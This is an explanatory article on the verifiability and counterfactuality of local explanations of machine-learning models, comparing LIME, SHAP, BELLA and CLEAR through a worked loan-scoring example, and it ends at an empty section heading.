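# Verifiability and Counterfactuality of Local Explanations in Machine Learning

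## What is a local explanation, and what do people use it for?

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer program has fitted to data. It takes in features, which are recorded facts about a case such as a person's income or blood sugar level, and returns an output, which may be a number (a credit score) or a class (high risk or low risk). A local explanation is a statement of why a model gave its output in one case. Lenders, hospitals and courts act on models' outputs, and the people affected often cannot see how the model works. Much of what those people can do with an explanation depends on its verifiability and counterfactuality. Verifiability means that a user can compute the output from the explanation and apply the same calculation to similar cases. Counterfactuality means that the explanation provides changes to the case that would change the output.

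A black-box model is a trained model whose outputs people can observe but whose workings they can't see or understand. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes two reasons for this: the function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or a company may own it and keep it secret. Deep neural networks are mostly black boxes for the first reason, but even a one-line scoring formula can be a black box to the people it scores if it is kept secret.

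The following invented example is of that second kind. A lender scores applicants by the formula f(i, y) = i × (y + 2), where i is income in tens of thousands and y is years in the job, and grants a loan if the score is 12 or more. The applicant does not see the formula. An applicant with an income of 20,000 and three years in the job, written (2, 3), scores 2 × 5 = 10 and is refused. Because the formula multiplies its two features, a further year in the job adds 2 points for someone who earns 20,000 and 4 points for someone who earns 40,000. An explanation that gives each feature one fixed weight cannot reproduce this difference for every applicant.

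### Local and global

In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) call a model globally interpretable when a person can follow its whole logic to all its possible outcomes, and locally interpretable when a person can understand only the reasons for a specific decision. "Income and years in the job both raise the score" is a global statement about the lender's model. A local explanation concerns a single explained input, x0, which here is the applicant (2, 3).

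Most local explanations cover not only x0 but also similar inputs, which form its neighbourhood. Similarity has to be defined, either with bounds (for example, incomes within 5,000 of the applicant's and at most one year more or less in the job) or with a measure of distance. Measuring distance requires deciding whether one year in the job counts as much as 10,000 of income, so the units matter. *BELLA* (Radulovic, Bifet and Suchanek, 2023), which fits a linear equation to the data points nearest to x0, rescales all numerical features to the same spread before measuring distance.

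Researchers do not agree on how to define the neighbourhood a local explanation covers. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) compares six methods that fit a simple model around the explained input, x0. Some sample random points around x0. Another finds the nearest input with the opposite decision and samples around that, and another replaces some of the values in x0 with values from the training data. All six aim to reflect the black-box model "locally", but they do not share a definition of the term. For one randomly picked record in a standard dataset, LIME and KernelSHAP, two of the best-known methods, gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. A user who receives an explanation without a stated neighbourhood therefore has little idea which other cases it covers.

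### Forms of explanation

One possible explanation of the refusal is a gradient, which lists the rate at which the output changes when each feature rises slightly and the others stay fixed. At (2, 3), the lender's score rises at a rate of 5 points per 10,000 of income and 2 points per year in the job.

A surrogate model is a simple model, usually a linear equation, fitted to imitate the black-box model in a neighbourhood. The user gets the equation instead of the black-box model. Near the applicant, the surrogate could be 5i + 2y − 6, which gives the correct score of 10 at (2, 3).

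A feature attribution gives each feature a number, which is its share of the output. Shapley-value methods borrow a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. In these methods, the shares add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score over some reference inputs, so the same applicant can get different shares when the reference inputs change.

A sufficient rule is a condition on some features under which the output stays the same, either always or with a stated probability. An example is "The lender refuses anyone who earns at most 20,000 and has at most three years in the job", which always holds because nobody in that group can score above 10.

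A counterfactual example is an input that is close to the one being explained but receives a different output. The applicant (2, 4) scores 12 and gets the loan, so one more year in the job would have been enough.

### Fidelity

Any of these explanations can misrepresent the model. Fidelity is how closely the explanation's value matches the black-box model's output. In one example from Radulovic and colleagues, the model predicts 551 and their equation gives 557. Guidotti and colleagues distinguish fidelity from accuracy, which is how closely the value matches the real outcome. If the lender's formula underrates a reliable borrower, a faithful explanation reproduces the low score.

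An explanation can easily match the model at x0 alone, so researchers usually measure fidelity over a neighbourhood. The experiments in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) use 50,000 synthetic inputs within a set radius and compute the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the surrogate's predictions and the black-box model's. The table shows why the neighbourhood matters by comparing the lender's score for four applicants with two explanations, the equation above and the statement "the score is 10".

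| Applicant (i, y) | Lender's score | 5i + 2y − 6 | "The score is 10" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| (3, 3) | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| (2, 4) | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| (3, 4) | 18 | 17 | 10 |

Both explanations are exact for the refused applicant. Over all four applicants, the equation has an error of 0.5 and the bare statement has an error of about 4.8.

Some authors require an explanation to do more than match the model's outputs. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) defines fidelity as agreement with the mechanisms that the model used to reach its prediction, so an explanation can match the outputs well and still lack fidelity. Rudin gives the example of models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most of them use age and criminal history and do not explicitly use race. Because both features correlate with race in the data, an explanation that mentions race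 could reproduce the predictions fairly well and still misdescribe the calculation. Someone who can only observe outputs cannot be sure that an explanation describes the calculation correctly. Radulovic and colleagues acknowledge that this limit applies to their own method, since an outsider cannot rule out that the model chose its outputs at random. But if many similar inputs get similar outputs, it is reasonable to infer that the features they share influenced those outputs.

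### Readable models and added explanations

Rudin concludes more broadly that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes settings and instead build models that need no separate explanation. These are usually small decision trees, short lists of if-then rules or linear equations. One test of such a model is whether it is simulatable, which *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) takes to mean that a person can take in the whole model at once and work out its output for any case by hand. A readable model answers the question "how does the model work?" An explanation added after training, called a post hoc explanation, answers a different question, which *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) phrases as "what else can the model tell me?"

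Rudin's argument against post-hoc explanations starts from the claim that every such explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the original model, and nobody would then need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell when it is wrong has no good grounds to trust any of it.

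This is a strong argument against a simple model presented as a stand-in for the whole black box, but a weaker one against a local explanation whose limits are stated. For applicants with exactly three years in the job, the lender's score is exactly five times income. That statement has perfect fidelity for these applicants, even though it is not the lender's formula. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) observes that local approximations are accurate only for a "slice" of a model. The danger is that a user applies one outside its slice without noticing.

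Researchers also disagree about how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. Rudin thinks that often none is lost on tabular data with meaningful features, and cites COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. A model with three rules, which uses only age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS does. Christoph Molnar, in the *Methods Overview* chapter of his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, puts more weight on flexibility, because a developer who keeps the explanation separate from the model can replace the model without changing the type of explanation. He also doubts that any but the simplest models should be called entirely interpretable. None of this helps the refused applicant much, since the lender's formula is already simple enough to work out in one's head, and the applicant needs an explanation because the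 lender keeps the formula secret.

### Three uses

How good an explanation is depends on what someone wants to do with it. Poyiadzi and colleagues contrast a customer who was refused credit and wants to know how accepted customers differ with a regulator who examines the same model for discrimination. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure an explanation's value by the improvement it makes possible on a specified decision task. They separate the best result that any agent could reach with the explanation, the part of that value which people's existing judgement does not already capture, and the effect on real people who receive it. An explanation that makes a good result possible may still do little for the people who receive it.

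Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, sorted explanations by the questions they answer, and used those questions in interviews with 20 designers of AI products at IBM. Feature attributions mainly answer "why?". Local rules also answer "how to still be this?", meaning what can change without changing the prediction, and counterfactual examples answer "how to be that?", meaning what would have to change to get a different one. Checking a decision, predicting similar cases, and finding out how to change the outcome each require something different from an explanation.

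Checking means finding out whether the output follows from the right data by the calculation that the decision-maker claims to have used. One reason to check is that the data may contain simple typing errors. The COMPAS score requires more than 130 factors, and Rudin points out that if 1% of entries contain a typing error, more than half of all surveys will have at least one.

A case from Austria shows how much a full check might require. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The agency then gave her information, including a score, that indicated very good credit standing. An expert appointed by a Vienna court listed what she would need: her own data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor in her case, and the intervals within which different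 data receive the same value. The expert said the agency should also give her a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU data protection law gives her a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied. A complex formula on its own would not meet that standard. The Court added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is much less than the expert wanted, since it may help her obtain a contract but would not let her recompute the score.

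A loan officer advising the next customer, or a regulator asking how the model treats a whole group, needs a local explanation that helps predict the model's output for similar cases. Radulovic and colleagues give the example of a diabetes warning. Telling a patient that their risk is high "because" they have a body mass index of 27, an A1C level (a measure of long-term blood sugar) of 7% and a blood sugar reading of 210 mg/dL doesn't tell them the risk for someone with slightly different numbers. It is more helpful to say that the risk is generally high above 25, 6.5% and 200 mg/dL. For this use, an explanation has to hold beyond x0, so its coverage (the share of inputs to which it applies) matters as well as its fidelity. The equation that gave 557 instead of 551, for example, came with a statement that it applied to 476 other cases.

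Someone who wants a different outcome needs to know much less about the model. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling people what would have changed the decision. For example, a refused borrower might be told that their income was £30,000 and that they would have been offered the loan at £45,000. Such a statement describes how the decision depends on facts outside the model, so the lender can give it without disclosing the model's internal logic. Unlike explanations for the other two uses, it has to describe a change the person can make. The smallest change is therefore not always the most helpful, and the paper suggests offering several options.

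An explanation can work for one of these uses but not another. Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that with three years in the job, the score is five times income. The applicant can check the score of 10, predict the score of any colleague with the same three years, and work out that an income of 24,000 would have raised the score to 12. But the applicant can only guess whether to wait another year. If the lender instead says only that a fourth year in the job would have secured the loan, the applicant knows what to do, but cannot check the score or tell that a colleague with an income of 30,000 and two years in the job would also get the loan.

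## What do verifiability and counterfactuality require?

Radulovic and colleagues name both properties in their paper on BELLA, the method that fits a linear equation to the data points nearest to x0. They first posted the paper in 2023, and Transactions on Machine Learning Research published it in 2025. They call an explanation verifiable if a user can compute the explained value from the feature values. For counterfactuality, the user has to name a target value, because BELLA explains models that output a number, which has no opposite class. For example, if a model values a phone company's customer at $300, an analyst might ask why the value is not $1,000. A counterfactual explanation then gives changes to the customer's record that would bring the output to $1,000.

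In their experiments and user study, they judge explanations by six properties in all. The table defines each property and compares BELLA with LIME, which fits a weighted linear equation to random points around x0, and SHAP, which computes Shapley values.

| Property | What it asks of an explanation | LIME | SHAP | BELLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Its value is close to the model's output | Approximate | Exact at x0 | Approximate |
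| Generality | It applies to other data points | To few | To none | To many |
| Simplicity | It uses few features | User sets the number | Uses nearly all | Uses fewer than SHAP |
| Robustness | Close data points get similar explanations | Middle score | Lowest score | Highest score |
| Verifiability | The user can compute the explained value from the feature values | No | No | Yes |
| Counterfactuality | It gives changes that would bring the output to a chosen target | No | No | Yes |

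Radulovic and colleagues designed BELLA to do well on these criteria, so its good results are expected. They compare it with only two other methods, partly because others, such as LORE, explain classifications and cannot handle a numerical output directly. The table's "no" for SHAP on counterfactuality is based on an argument in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2019). A Shapley value measures how the expected output changes when a feature's value goes from unknown to known, so it doesn't estimate what would happen if the feature rose by a particular amount.

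SHAP gets a "no" for verifiability even though its shares add up exactly to the model's output. Suppose the lender compares the refused applicant, who scored 10, with a single reference applicant, who has an income of 30,000 and four years in the job and scores 18. The Shapley values are −5.5 for income and −2.5 for years, and 18 − 5.5 − 2.5 = 10. The applicant can check this addition, but the explanation doesn't show how an income of 20,000 turned into −5.5, or what the share would be at 21,000. Radulovic and colleagues' definition requires the calculation to start from the feature values, and this one starts from the Shapley values, which the user must take on trust.

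BELLA's equation for the phone customer does start from the feature values:

value = 458.47 + 190.27 × call time − 102.91 × age + 480.08 × text messages − 17.71 × distinct numbers called

Each feature is on a scale where 0 is the average customer and 1 is one standard deviation above the average. This customer has 2.18 for call time, −0.11 for age, −0.65 for text messages and 0.90 for distinct numbers. Putting these values into the equation gives 556.59. The paper reports 557.68, and rounding the features to two decimals is enough to explain the difference. The user can also apply the equation to another customer. For someone with the same record but one standard deviation less call time, the result is 190.27 lower.

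### What "verifiable" can hide

A person who hears that an explanation is verifiable might expect any of three things. They might expect to be able to compute a value at x0, or to repeat the calculation for a neighbouring input x, or to get a result at x that is close to what the model would output there. If f is the model and g is the formula in the explanation, closeness means that

|g(x) − f(x)| ≤ e for every x in a stated neighbourhood,

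where e is the largest error that the user is prepared to accept.

BELLA's definition of verifiability covers only calculating a value from the equation. That "explained value" was 557.68, while the model's prediction was 551.08. Closeness to the model is listed separately as fidelity, which Radulovic and colleagues measure as an average error. An average error is a weaker guarantee than an error limit that holds everywhere. For the four applicants used earlier to compare the lender's score with the equation 5i + 2y − 6, the root mean squared error was 0.5, but the equation was off by one point for one applicant.

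In the lender's case the error has an exact form. Subtracting the equation from the lender's formula gives

i(y + 2) − (5i + 2y − 6) = (i − 2)(y − 3).

The error is the difference between a person's income and the refused applicant's, in tens of thousands, multiplied by the difference in their years in the job. If only one of the two changes, the error is zero, however large the change. If income stays within 5,000 of the applicant's and years in the job within one year, the error is at most 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the equation meets the closeness condition with e = 0.5.

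Outside those bounds the equation is just as easy to calculate, but its answer can be badly wrong. For someone who earns 10,000 and has nine years in the job, the equation gives 17, above the 12 points needed for a loan, but the lender's formula gives 11 and the lender refuses. Someone who tested the equation by changing one feature at a time would never discover the problem, because the equation would match the lender's formula exactly in every test.

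Even a small error can make the prediction wrong near the threshold. An applicant with an income of 25,000 and two years and nine months in the job scores exactly 12 by the equation and 11.875 by the lender's formula. The equation predicts a loan that the lender refuses, even though this applicant is inside the neighbourhood. A user who knows that e is 0.5 can tell that a computed score of 12.5 or more guarantees a loan, a score below 11.5 guarantees a refusal, and anything in between is uncertain.

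A user cannot work out e from the equation alone, because that requires the model's outputs. White and d'Avila Garcez measured this error in an example from an online LIME tutorial, in which a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) classifies iris flowers. LIME displays the coefficients of its fitted equation but not the value the equation gives, so they extracted those values and compared them with the forest's probabilities. In about 20% of the explanations, the two differed by more than 0.4. A reader who calculated the equation's value correctly might well have mistaken it for the forest's probability.

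They therefore argue that an explanation should include a measure of how well it matches the model. Otherwise, a user who computes a value successfully may trust the explanation more without having more reason to.

### One change that works, or an answer to any question

"Counterfactual" can also promise more or less. The smallest promise is to name one change that would alter the output. The largest is to answer any question of the form "what if the input had been different?" For the refused applicant, "one more year in the job would have been enough" meets the smallest promise. It doesn't help an applicant who asks what would happen with an income of 25,000 and only two years in the job. (The score would still be 10.)

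White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, describe how much a single counterfactual example leaves unexplained. A bank's model refuses a loan to a Mr Jones, who earns $32,000, and the explanation is that he would have received it if he earned $35,000. His chances might improve steadily with each extra dollar, the model might ignore his salary until it reaches $35,000, or $34,000 might be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA course. The explanation is true in all three cases, so Mr Jones cannot tell which one applies to him.

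Several counterfactual examples narrow the possibilities but still do not show how the features combine. In their 2019 paper, White and d'Avila Garcez suppose that a model gives Mr Jones a 0.75 probability of defaulting. A list of changes that would get him the loan leaves out what each feature contributed to the 0.75 and how the features interact. For example, years of employment might count only for people who earn less than $34,000.

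All of these questions concern what the model would output if someone typed in different values. A person who tries to bring those values about may get a different result, because changing one fact about a life often changes others. Suppose the refused applicant moves to a new employer for an income of 30,000. If years in the job had stayed at three, the score would have risen from 10 to 15, but the move resets the years to zero and the score falls to 6. White and d'Avila Garcez report that Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues made this objection to counterfactual methods in general. Karimi and colleagues propose modelling how a person's features affect each other, but they concede that the true causal relations are rarely known. An explanation can therefore have counterfactuality, in the sense of being right about the model, and still give bad advice.

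### Woodward's account of explanation

The demand for more than one example comes from philosophy of science. In 1948, Hempel and Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and the facts of the case. A well-known counterexample is John Jones, a man who regularly takes birth control pills. Every man who does so avoids pregnancy, so Jones will too. The derivation is valid and its premises are true, but the pills don't explain why he avoids pregnancy, because he wouldn't have become pregnant without them either.

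The philosopher James Woodward's account, published in 2003, requires an explanation to show what would have happened under different conditions. Explaining why a variable Y has the value y requires a generalisation that relates changes in another variable X to changes in Y, and the fact that X has the value x. The generalisation must be at least approximately true and must give y when X is x. It must also correctly give a different value of Y for at least one other value of X. "Men who take the pill avoid pregnancy" fails this last condition because a man who stopped taking the pill would still not become pregnant.

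Woodward requires the change in X to be an intervention, meaning that something outside the system sets X, and Y changes only because X does. Interventions are hard on people or economies but easy on a machine-learning model, since anyone who can run the model can change one feature, keep the others fixed and read off the new output. White and d'Avila Garcez therefore treat the feature values as the causes of a prediction. A generalisation that holds only for a limited range of inputs is still acceptable and gives a local explanation.

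White and d'Avila Garcez built their method, CLEAR (Counterfactual Local Explanations via Regression), on Woodward's account of explanation. As they use it, a satisfactory explanation shows patterns of counterfactual dependence by answering a set of "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. The generalisation used to answer them can be a regression equation fitted around x0, and its range should extend at least as far as the inputs at which the decision changes. The equation then supports the counterfactual examples, because a user can see from it why the changes in those examples alter the decision.

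White and d'Avila Garcez also criticise the philosophical basis of Wachter and colleagues' proposal to explain a decision by stating what would have changed it. Wachter and colleagues cite Robert Nozick's analysis of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. White and d'Avila Garcez object that Wachter and colleagues give no argument connecting this condition to their definition of an explanation.

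Woodward's definition supports White and d'Avila Garcez's conclusion less firmly than they suggest. Taken literally, it requires the generalisation to be right at only one changed value. The equation 5i + 2y − 6 meets this requirement because it is right at (2, 4), and it would still do so if it were wrong about most other applicants. Their case for an equation that holds across a neighbourhood rests more on the idea that an explanation is better if it answers more questions. That is a good reason when the aim is to understand the model. It matters less to a refused borrower who just wants one change that would secure the loan, but White and d'Avila Garcez say they are concerned with understanding a prediction rather than with recourse.

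### Does either property imply the other?

In their weak forms, neither verifiability nor counterfactuality requires the other. The applicant who receives the shares −5.5 and −2.5 can recompute the score of 10 but learns of no change that would raise it to 12. The applicant who learns that (2, 4) gets the loan knows a change that works but cannot compute any score. The sum of shares is not fully verifiable by BELLA's definition, but a better example leads to the same result. The rule "For anyone who earns 10,000 and has at most nine years in the job, the score is the number of years plus two" is exact and easy to apply to other people, but it gives no change that leads to a loan, because nobody it covers scores above 11.

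White and d'Avila Garcez reject the argument, made on behalf of LIME, that an equation with all the relevant features is enough to provide counterfactuals. The refused applicant can use such an equation to find a correct counterfactual, by setting 5i + 2y − 6 equal to 12 and keeping income at 2, which gives y = 4. But if an equation contains squared terms, the user has to solve a quadratic. The other two objections are that g may not match f where it needs to. If the equation puts x0 itself in the wrong class, any change calculated from it will be false. LIME also gives most weight to points very close to x0, while the points that matter for a counterfactual lie at the boundary where the decision changes.

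In one of CLEAR's reports, a neural network gave a patient a 0.72 probability of diabetes, and the patient's blood glucose was 0.24 on a standardised scale. According to CLEAR's equation, the classification would change if glucose fell to −0.72. A direct search on the network showed that it would change only at −1.08. CLEAR reports this difference as an error. Without that information, a user relying on the equation would underestimate how far glucose had to fall.

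Radulovic and colleagues also keep the two tasks separate. They state that the changes needed to reach a target cannot be determined from the local equation alone, and BELLA instead looks for actual data points whose values are near the target. *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, which evaluates local linear explanations, scores agreement with the model at the explained input separately from how well the explanation works as a guide to changing the output.

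An explanation can have both properties if its equation is close to the model throughout a large enough neighbourhood. Suppose a decision changes when f reaches a threshold t, and g is never more than e away from f in the neighbourhood. Then any input there with g(x) ≥ t + e is certain to get the better decision. With the lender's threshold of 12 and e = 0.5, the applicant needs a score of at least 12.5 from the equation to be certain. An income of 25,000 and three and a half years in the job gives 13.5, so this change is safe, and the lender's own score there is 13.75. The change to (2, 4) also works, but the equation gives exactly 12, so the applicant cannot be sure of it from the equation.

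If the neighbourhood is too small, a verifiable equation does not show the applicant how to get a loan. For incomes within 1,000 of the applicant's and job tenures within three months, the equation is accurate to 0.025 points, but the highest score anyone can reach is 11.025, so the applicant learns only that no change this small would help. This is why White and d'Avila Garcez want the neighbourhood to reach from x0 to just beyond the decision boundary, even if x0 is far from it and the result seems less "local".

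Conversely, an explanation that correctly answered every "what if" question in a neighbourhood would be equivalent to a function that agrees with the model there. If the user could work out that function, the explanation would be verifiable with e = 0. But the answers can also come from a source that the user cannot reproduce. For example, if the lender provided a web form that returned the score for any income and number of years, the applicant could explore every alternative but could not calculate any score without the form.

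### Other meanings of "verifiable"

In computer science, verifying a system often means proving something about it. Morales, Gisolfi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Robust Model-Centric Explanations for Critical Decision-Making*, recommend this approach for trained models. They express questions about a model's behaviour as Boolean satisfiability problems, in which a program searches for values that make a logical formula true. For instance, a user can ask whether any applicant who earns at most 20,000 and has at most three years in the job gets a loan. The program either finds such an applicant or proves that there is none. Morales and colleagues contrast this approach with LIME and SHAP, which they describe as data-centric. They found that explanations from these two methods could be brittle.

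A proof of this kind is different from a calculation that a user can do, since a company could prove a fact about its model that no customer could check by hand. But a proof is the most secure way to establish closeness. For example, the bound of 0.5 on the error of 5i + 2y − 6 could be proved only because the lender's formula was available. The applicant, who sees neither the formula nor the model's other outputs, would have to rely on someone else for the proof.

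In research on people who take advice from AI systems, "verifiable" can mean that the person can check whether the advice is correct. Suppose a model advises a loan officer that an applicant will default. Recomputing the score shows that the advice follows from the formula, but not whether the applicant would have repaid. An explanation that points to a missed payment gives the officer something to look up in the applicant's file, even if it contains no formula. Verifiability as defined here instead involves checking a calculation against the model's output.

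### Other lists of properties

BELLA's list of requirements is one of many. *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (2021), which extends CLEAR to images, requires explanations to be contrastive, counterfactual and measurable. A contrastive explanation gives the reason the model produced this output rather than a particular alternative. "Measurable" means that the method reports its fidelity to the model. Unlike BELLA's list, these requirements do not include simplicity or generality.

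White and d'Avila Garcez also collect common requirements that apply only to counterfactual examples. The example should be close to the original input, change only a few features, and avoid changes that a person cannot make, such as becoming younger. It should also resemble real cases in the training data and be quick to compute. An example could satisfy all of these requirements and have no verifiability, because none of them requires the user to be able to calculate the output.

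Requirements can also conflict, because a more accurate equation may need squares and products of features, which make it harder to use. CLEAR's equation for the diabetes patient has a constant and eleven terms, including two squares and the product of insulin and age. A data scientist could compute this easily, but few patients could.

White and d'Avila Garcez respond that different users need different amounts of the explanation. A data scientist may want the equation that matches the model most closely, partly because an implausible term in it can be a sign that the prediction is untrustworthy. They suggest that a bank customer may want to know only which features mattered most. Guo and colleagues similarly hold that an explanation's value depends on the decision it is meant to improve. But a customer who receives only a ranking of features cannot compute the score or tell what change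 would secure the loan.

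## Can gradients and LIME be applied to neighbouring inputs?

The gradient of the lender's score at the refused applicant, (2, 3), is (5, 2): 5 points per 10,000 of income and 2 points per year in the job. The first rate is y + 2 and the second is i, so they vary from applicant to applicant, and anyone who uses them for a neighbour has to assume that they stay the same nearby. On that assumption, a neighbour's score is the refused applicant's score plus each rate times the difference in that feature:

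g(i, y) = 10 + 5(i − 2) + 2(y − 3)

This equation describes the tangent plane, the flat surface that touches the curved surface of scores at (2, 3) and has the same slope there. Multiplied out, it is 5i + 2y − 6, the surrogate from the earlier examples. For a model f with any number of features, the tangent plane is

g(x) = f(x0) + the sum, over all features j, of (rate for feature j at x0) × (xj − x0j).

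As in the earlier table, the plane gives the correct 15 at (3, 3), but 17 instead of 18 at (3, 4). It misses a point because the two features interact. The plane adds 2 points for the extra year, which is the rate for someone who earns 20,000, but an extra year is worth 3 points to someone who earns 30,000. When both features rise, the plane underestimates the score, so an applicant who improves both does at least as well as it predicts. For other models the plane can err in either direction, and bounding its error requires a bound on how fast the rates change.

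A gradient without the output value does not give the score. If the lender added 4 points to everybody's score, the refused applicant would have 14 points and a loan, but the gradient would still be (5, 2). An applicant who receives only these two rates can estimate that a colleague who earns 10,000 more would score 5 points more, but can't work out either score or how far they themselves are from the threshold. Once the lender adds that the score is 10 and the threshold is 12, the applicant can work out that 4,000 more income or one more year would be enough.

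The gradient also depends on which output the lender explains. Suppose the lender explains the decision (1 for a loan, 0 for a refusal) instead of the score. A slight change to either feature leaves the decision at 0, so the gradient is (0, 0) and the tangent plane predicts a refusal for everyone. Decision trees and random forests cause the same problem because their outputs change in steps. One solution is to fit a smooth function to the whole model and take the gradient of that function. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, tested a method of this kind on classifiers whose important features were known. The method found few of those features, probably because a smooth function is hard to fit to a model with so many inputs.

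A gradient is also easy to mistake for a feature's contribution to the score. Suppose the lender added a bonus of five points minus one point per credit card. An applicant with two cards would gain three points from this part of the formula, but the gradient for cards would be −1. For this reason, *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021) objects to using gradients as the correct answer when testing methods that report contributions. Someone who wants to change the outcome still needs the gradient, because it shows that a third card would lower the score by one point.

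### How LIME fits its equation

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits an equation to the model's outputs at many altered versions of x0, instead of measuring slopes at x0. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the following steps for a text classifier.

1. LIME rewrites x0 in simplified features that a person can understand. For a text, each feature records whether a particular word is present (1) or absent (0), even if the model itself uses something more complicated. The original text has a 1 for every word it contains.
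2. It creates samples by deleting random words from the text. The number of deleted words is random too.
3. It runs the black-box model on each sample and records the output.
4. It gives each sample a weight, which is higher the closer the sample is to x0.
5. It selects at most K words with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by weighted least squares.

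In general terms, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g),

where L measures how badly g imitates the black-box model f near x0, and Ω penalises complexity. For linear equations,

L = the sum, over all samples z, of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here z′ is the sample in simplified features, and π(z) = exp(−D(x0, z)²/σ²) is its weight. D is a distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. Ω is zero if g uses at most a fixed number K of features and infinite otherwise.

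A user who has the intercept and coefficients of LIME's fitted equation can estimate the model's output for any shortened version of a text by adding the intercept to the coefficients of the remaining words. The neighbourhood contains only shortened versions, so the equation gives no estimate for a text with a new word.

### Bins instead of units

A table of incomes and years has no words to delete, so the standard implementation needs another kind of simplified feature. According to the LIME package's documentation, it by default divides every numerical feature into four bins at the quartiles. The source code in *lime tabular*, the module for tables, then draws a bin at random for each feature of each sample. The simplified feature is 1 if the sample is in the same bin as x0 and 0 otherwise. Each coefficient therefore applies to a bin, and the equation has no term for an extra 10,000 of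 income.

Suppose the lender's past applicants have incomes spread evenly from 10,000 to 90,000, and from zero to eight years in the job. The quartile bins are then 20,000 and two years wide. The refused applicant falls into the lowest income bin (up to 30,000) and the second bin for years (over two and up to four). LIME would fit an equation of the form

g = intercept + a × (income is in the applicant's bin) + b × (years are in the applicant's bin),

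where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false.

If all samples had equal weight, a would be the average score inside the income bin minus the average score outside it. Inside, the average income is 2 and the average of y + 2 is 6, which gives 12 points. Outside, the average income is 6, which gives 36 points, so a would be −24. The same calculation for years gives b ≈ −6.7. With LIME's default weights, a is −23.5, b is −6.2 and the intercept is 37.4.

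The negative coefficient for years could easily mislead the applicant, because every extra year raises the lender's score. It is negative because people with two to four years in the job score lower than the average of everyone else, even though that average includes people with less than two years, who score lower still. The coefficient correctly compares the applicant's bin with all the other bins combined, but it does not show how another year would change the score.

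The equation gives the applicant 37.4 − 23.5 − 6.2 = 7.7 points, while the true score is 10. It gives 7.7 points to everyone in the same two bins, including the applicants (2, 3), (3, 3), (2, 4) and (3, 4), to whom the lender gives 10, 15, 12 and 18 points. The two simplest ways to get the loan, an income of 24,000 or a fourth year in the job, also lie inside these bins, so neither would change the score under the equation.

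Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) prove in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that, apart from random variation, any two inputs in the same bins receive the same explanation. Since most models vary within a bin, the surrogate cannot match the model at every input it is supposed to explain. But two very similar inputs on opposite sides of a bin boundary can receive quite different explanations. Users can choose thinner bins or switch binning off, but binning is the default because a statement such as "income up to 30,000 counted against you" is easier to grasp than a slope.

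### The missing intercept and neighbourhood

Even for the applicant's own score, a user needs the intercept to add up LIME's equation. The LIME package computes the intercept, the equation's value at x0 and a measure of fit called R². The *lime tabular* code stores all three in the explanation object, where a programmer can look them up. However, the list of results that LIME returns contains only bin descriptions and coefficients, and the standard display is a bar chart of those coefficients beside the model's prediction. The refused applicant would see a score of 10 and two bars of −23.5 and −6.2, and could not calculate the score from the bars. LIME therefore fails the test of verifiability here because its display omits an intercept that the package has already computed.

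The neighbourhood is harder to specify, because LIME's default sampling for tabular data has no boundary. Poyiadzi and colleagues, in their comparison of six surrogate methods, describe LIME as sampling from a normal distribution centred on x0. The package can do this, but only with binning switched off. With the default binning, LIME samples from the whole range of the data and favours points near x0 only by giving them more weight.

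LIME's default weights only mildly favour samples close to x0. A sample's weight is exp(−m/(1.125d)), where d is the number of features and m is the number on which the sample and x0 fall into different bins. A sample that shares no bin with x0 has m = d, so its weight is exp(−1/1.125), or about 0.41, however many features there are. In the loan example, someone with an income of 90,000 and eight years in the job counts about 41% as much as the applicant's closest neighbour.

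A narrower weighting is not always better. The documentation of ELI5, another Python implementation of LIME, warns that the weights can be so low for most samples that the area around x0 is too small to be interesting. Garreau and von Luxburg show that with bins, all coefficients shrink towards zero as the weighting gets very narrow. They consider the default width satisfactory, but on a model of wine data they found a coefficient whose sign depended on the width. A user who doesn't know the width can't rule out that another reasonable choice would have reversed the sign.

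Repeated runs of LIME can also differ, because the samples are random unless the user sets a random seed. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the method as fairly robust to this noise because it weights the samples. But in most of their experiments, Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times on each input and reported the spread of every coefficient. They prove that the coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows, so taking more samples reduces the variation between runs. Setting a seed makes every run give the same result, but does not bring that result closer to those values.

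### What LIME recovers from a linear model

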